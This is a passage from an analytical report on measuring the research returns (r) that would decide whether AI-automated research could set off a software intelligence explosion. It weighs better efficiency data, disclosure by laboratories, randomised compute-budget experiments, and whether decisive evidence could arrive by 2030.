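Evidence of acceleration would also leave open how extreme the growth could become. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. If dA/dt equals A ln A, for example, ln A grows exponentially. Ord argues that reaching infinity in finite time requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero. Li and colleagues prove that if each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy, efficiency never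 becomes infinite, however large r is. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, ln A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still very fast. Forecasting the speed of an explosion would therefore require data on how long training and deployment take, as well as an estimate of r.

### What better efficiency data would resolve

Waiting for more data is slow, so it matters which measurements an analyst improves first. Tadepalli (October 2026) addresses this with a model in which a software intelligence explosion depends on two conditions.

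The first is that the efficiency returns exceed one. Efficiency returns are the value of r when efficiency is measured mainly by the compute needed to run AI on tasks it can already do. The estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The other condition concerns the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. People have to do the remaining tasks, and these hold up the rest of the research however cheap automated work becomes. The capability returns measure how many times this human limit on research doubles when research input doubles. Tadepalli calculates them as

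(task-length index × software's share × growth of the time horizon)/((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

METR's time horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023, and software accounts for about 46% of that growth. The task-length index, which describes how quickly long tasks become rare, is 1.31. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61. These values give an estimate of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

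The capability returns look well above one, but the task-length index is estimated from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all 27 tasks longer than one hour lowers the index to 0.52, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4.

In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. The 49% is not meant as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and the possibility that AI becomes better than the best human researchers at choosing what to work on.

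Knowing efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove only 24%. A discovery equally likely to lower the 49% probability of an explosion to about 15% or raise it to about 83% would also remove 45% of the variance.

But even knowing efficiency growth exactly might not settle whether the efficiency returns exceed one. Tadepalli's range for research input growth is 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year. If efficiency growth were exactly 0.92, the returns could still be between 0.80 and 1.44. They would be clearly above one only if efficiency grew by more than 1.15 a year, and clearly below one only if it grew by less than 0.64. Under Tadepalli's distribution, there is a 47% chance that the true rate of efficiency growth is outside that range.

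More data would soon make some of these estimates more precise. The estimate that gets half the weight in Tadepalli's average covers only 19 months of prices for open models. It puts efficiency growth at 1.17 log points a year, with a standard error of about 0.45. Another 19 months of similar data would double the record and reduce the standard error to about 0.16 if the errors are independent, or 0.32 if shocks accumulate. Estimates based on longer records would improve more slowly, since doubling a ten-year record takes another ten years.

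### Faster ways to learn about r

#### Larger changes in research effort

When research input grows smoothly, λ and β are hard to separate. A sudden change is much more informative. Suppose a laboratory's research effort rises by a factor of k within a few months, and an analyst can measure the resulting change in the logarithm of the growth rate with a standard error of 0.35. The standard error of λ is then

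0.35/ln k

The standard error would be 0.50 for a doubling of research input and 0.15 for a tenfold rise. An analyst would need 11 separate doublings to match the precision of one tenfold rise. The analyst could then estimate β from how quickly the extra growth fades. With a β of 1 and efficiency growing at 0.92 log points a year, most of the extra growth would fade within about two years.

Sudden cuts in research effort would be as informative as sudden increases, but laboratories rarely make either in isolation. A company that hires rapidly usually buys more chips at the same time, and it may do both because it expects faster progress. Automation could produce a much larger rise in research effort than any hiring surge, although by then the event forecasters want to predict might already have begun.

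Comparing laboratories also adds variation without requiring more years of data. Whitfill and Wu did this with compute and staff at four laboratories. If every laboratory had an independent ten-year record, 13 or 14 laboratories would give as much precision as 134 years from one. But the records aren't independent, because researchers at different laboratories read the same papers and move between employers, and the laboratories buy the same chips. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, no number of laboratories could give more precision than two independent ones.

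#### Disclosure by laboratories

Laboratories already hold much of the missing data, and publishing old records would immediately improve the estimates for past years. In the example where efficiency errors contribute 0.30 and input errors 0.15, halving the efficiency error would reduce the standard error of ln r from 0.34 to 0.21. If all the errors are independent, achieving the same reduction by waiting would take about three and a half years. Disclosure can also reduce permanent errors, which waiting can't, but it can't reduce uncertainty from luck in research.

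According to Chan and colleagues, better estimates of r require data on how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. An analyst with several years of those figures would no longer have to choose between staff and compute as a proxy, or guess how much work AI does. Chan and colleagues suggest standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, so companies wouldn't have to publish the figures. Current reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI inside companies or don't specify what to report.

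Voluntary disclosure has improved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented previously unpublished internal data, and Chan and colleagues cite its finding that AI wrote only a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than four-fifths by May 2026. OpenAI reported that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. As Li and colleagues point out, such numbers describe activity rather than effective research effort, and an agent's workday may be worth much more or much less than a person's.

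In a METR (2026) note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two of its authors write that laboratories could release many more useful facts, and that the paper contains a wish list. They consider the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. To measure it, a laboratory would have to report how much its AI systems contributed and how much efficiency improved over the same months.

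#### Randomised compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Random assignment removes the problem that promising projects attract more resources, which more years of historical data cannot fix.

Such an experiment could be fairly small. Suppose the log efficiency gains of teams with the same budget have a standard deviation of 1, and that 1% more compute raises a team's average log gain by 0.005. With a fourfold difference in budgets, an experimenter would need about 33 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With a tenfold difference, 12 would be enough.

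An experiment lasting a few months could reduce the overall uncertainty more than decades of additional data on past trends, because its result would bear on one of the largest disagreements about software intelligence explosions. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for a fixed supply of compute cuts the effective returns to a third of r, a change of 1.1 on a log scale. That is over three times the standard error from a ten-year record.

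A short experiment shows how much a team gains from extra compute today. It would not measure r, which also depends on β, or how much harder progress becomes after the field has advanced. To estimate β, experimenters could start some teams from older software, but those teams would already know which later ideas worked. An experiment with separate teams also wouldn't show how much researchers duplicate each other's work when the whole field expands. Results from small models may not hold for the largest ones, and Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing this needs as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

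### Whether decisive evidence could arrive by 2030

According to a forecast published in January 2026, some evidence about whether software alone could produce an explosion would appear within a year, and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. Four more years of ordinary data would probably not be enough to settle the question. Extending a ten-year record to 14 years lowers the standard error of ln r from 0.34 to 0.21 if errors are independent, or to 0.29 if shocks accumulate. The confidence interval would then exclude one only if r were at least about 1.5 or below about 0.67 in the first case, or at least about 1.8 or below about 0.57 in the second.

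The forecast relied mainly on other kinds of evidence, such as faster progress as laboratories automate their research and signs of how much compute useful experiments require. This makes 2030 more plausible. If AI took over all research by 2028 and r were 1.39, an observer with ideal data would detect the acceleration within about a year and a half on average, even with Li and colleagues' doubling-sized ideas. But laboratories are also increasing their compute, as the forecast noted, so the observer would have to know how much of the acceleration came from automation and how much from compute.

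A more fundamental objection is that automation may change r while analysts are measuring it. AI systems doing research might eventually contribute something that human organisations can't increase, such as an ability to learn from far fewer experiments. The returns to hiring more people would then be a poor guide to the returns to automated research. On this view, seeing no explosion at one level of AI capability is also little reassurance that there won't be one at the next.

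The reply is that early automated research, with people still managing it, will probably resemble a large increase in ordinary research labour. If the returns to that labour are low, the feedback loop is less likely to start. This seems right for the first stages of automation, but it gives less reason to trust the estimate at later stages. Chan and colleagues say that r could rise if more capable AI adds more to research than an equivalent number of extra workers, or fall if growth in compute slows.

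If r changes over time, old data become misleading. Suppose r drifts at random, typically by about 10% a year (0.1 in ln r). A longer record then reduces the random error in the estimate but includes more years in which r was different. With independent errors, the best record length is about 17 years, which gives a standard error of 0.29 for the current value of ln r. With accumulating shocks, the best length is about 19 years and the standard error is 0.35. Adding earlier years would make the estimate worse in both cases. The 95% interval would exclude 1 only if r were above roughly 1.8 in the first case or 2.0 in the second.
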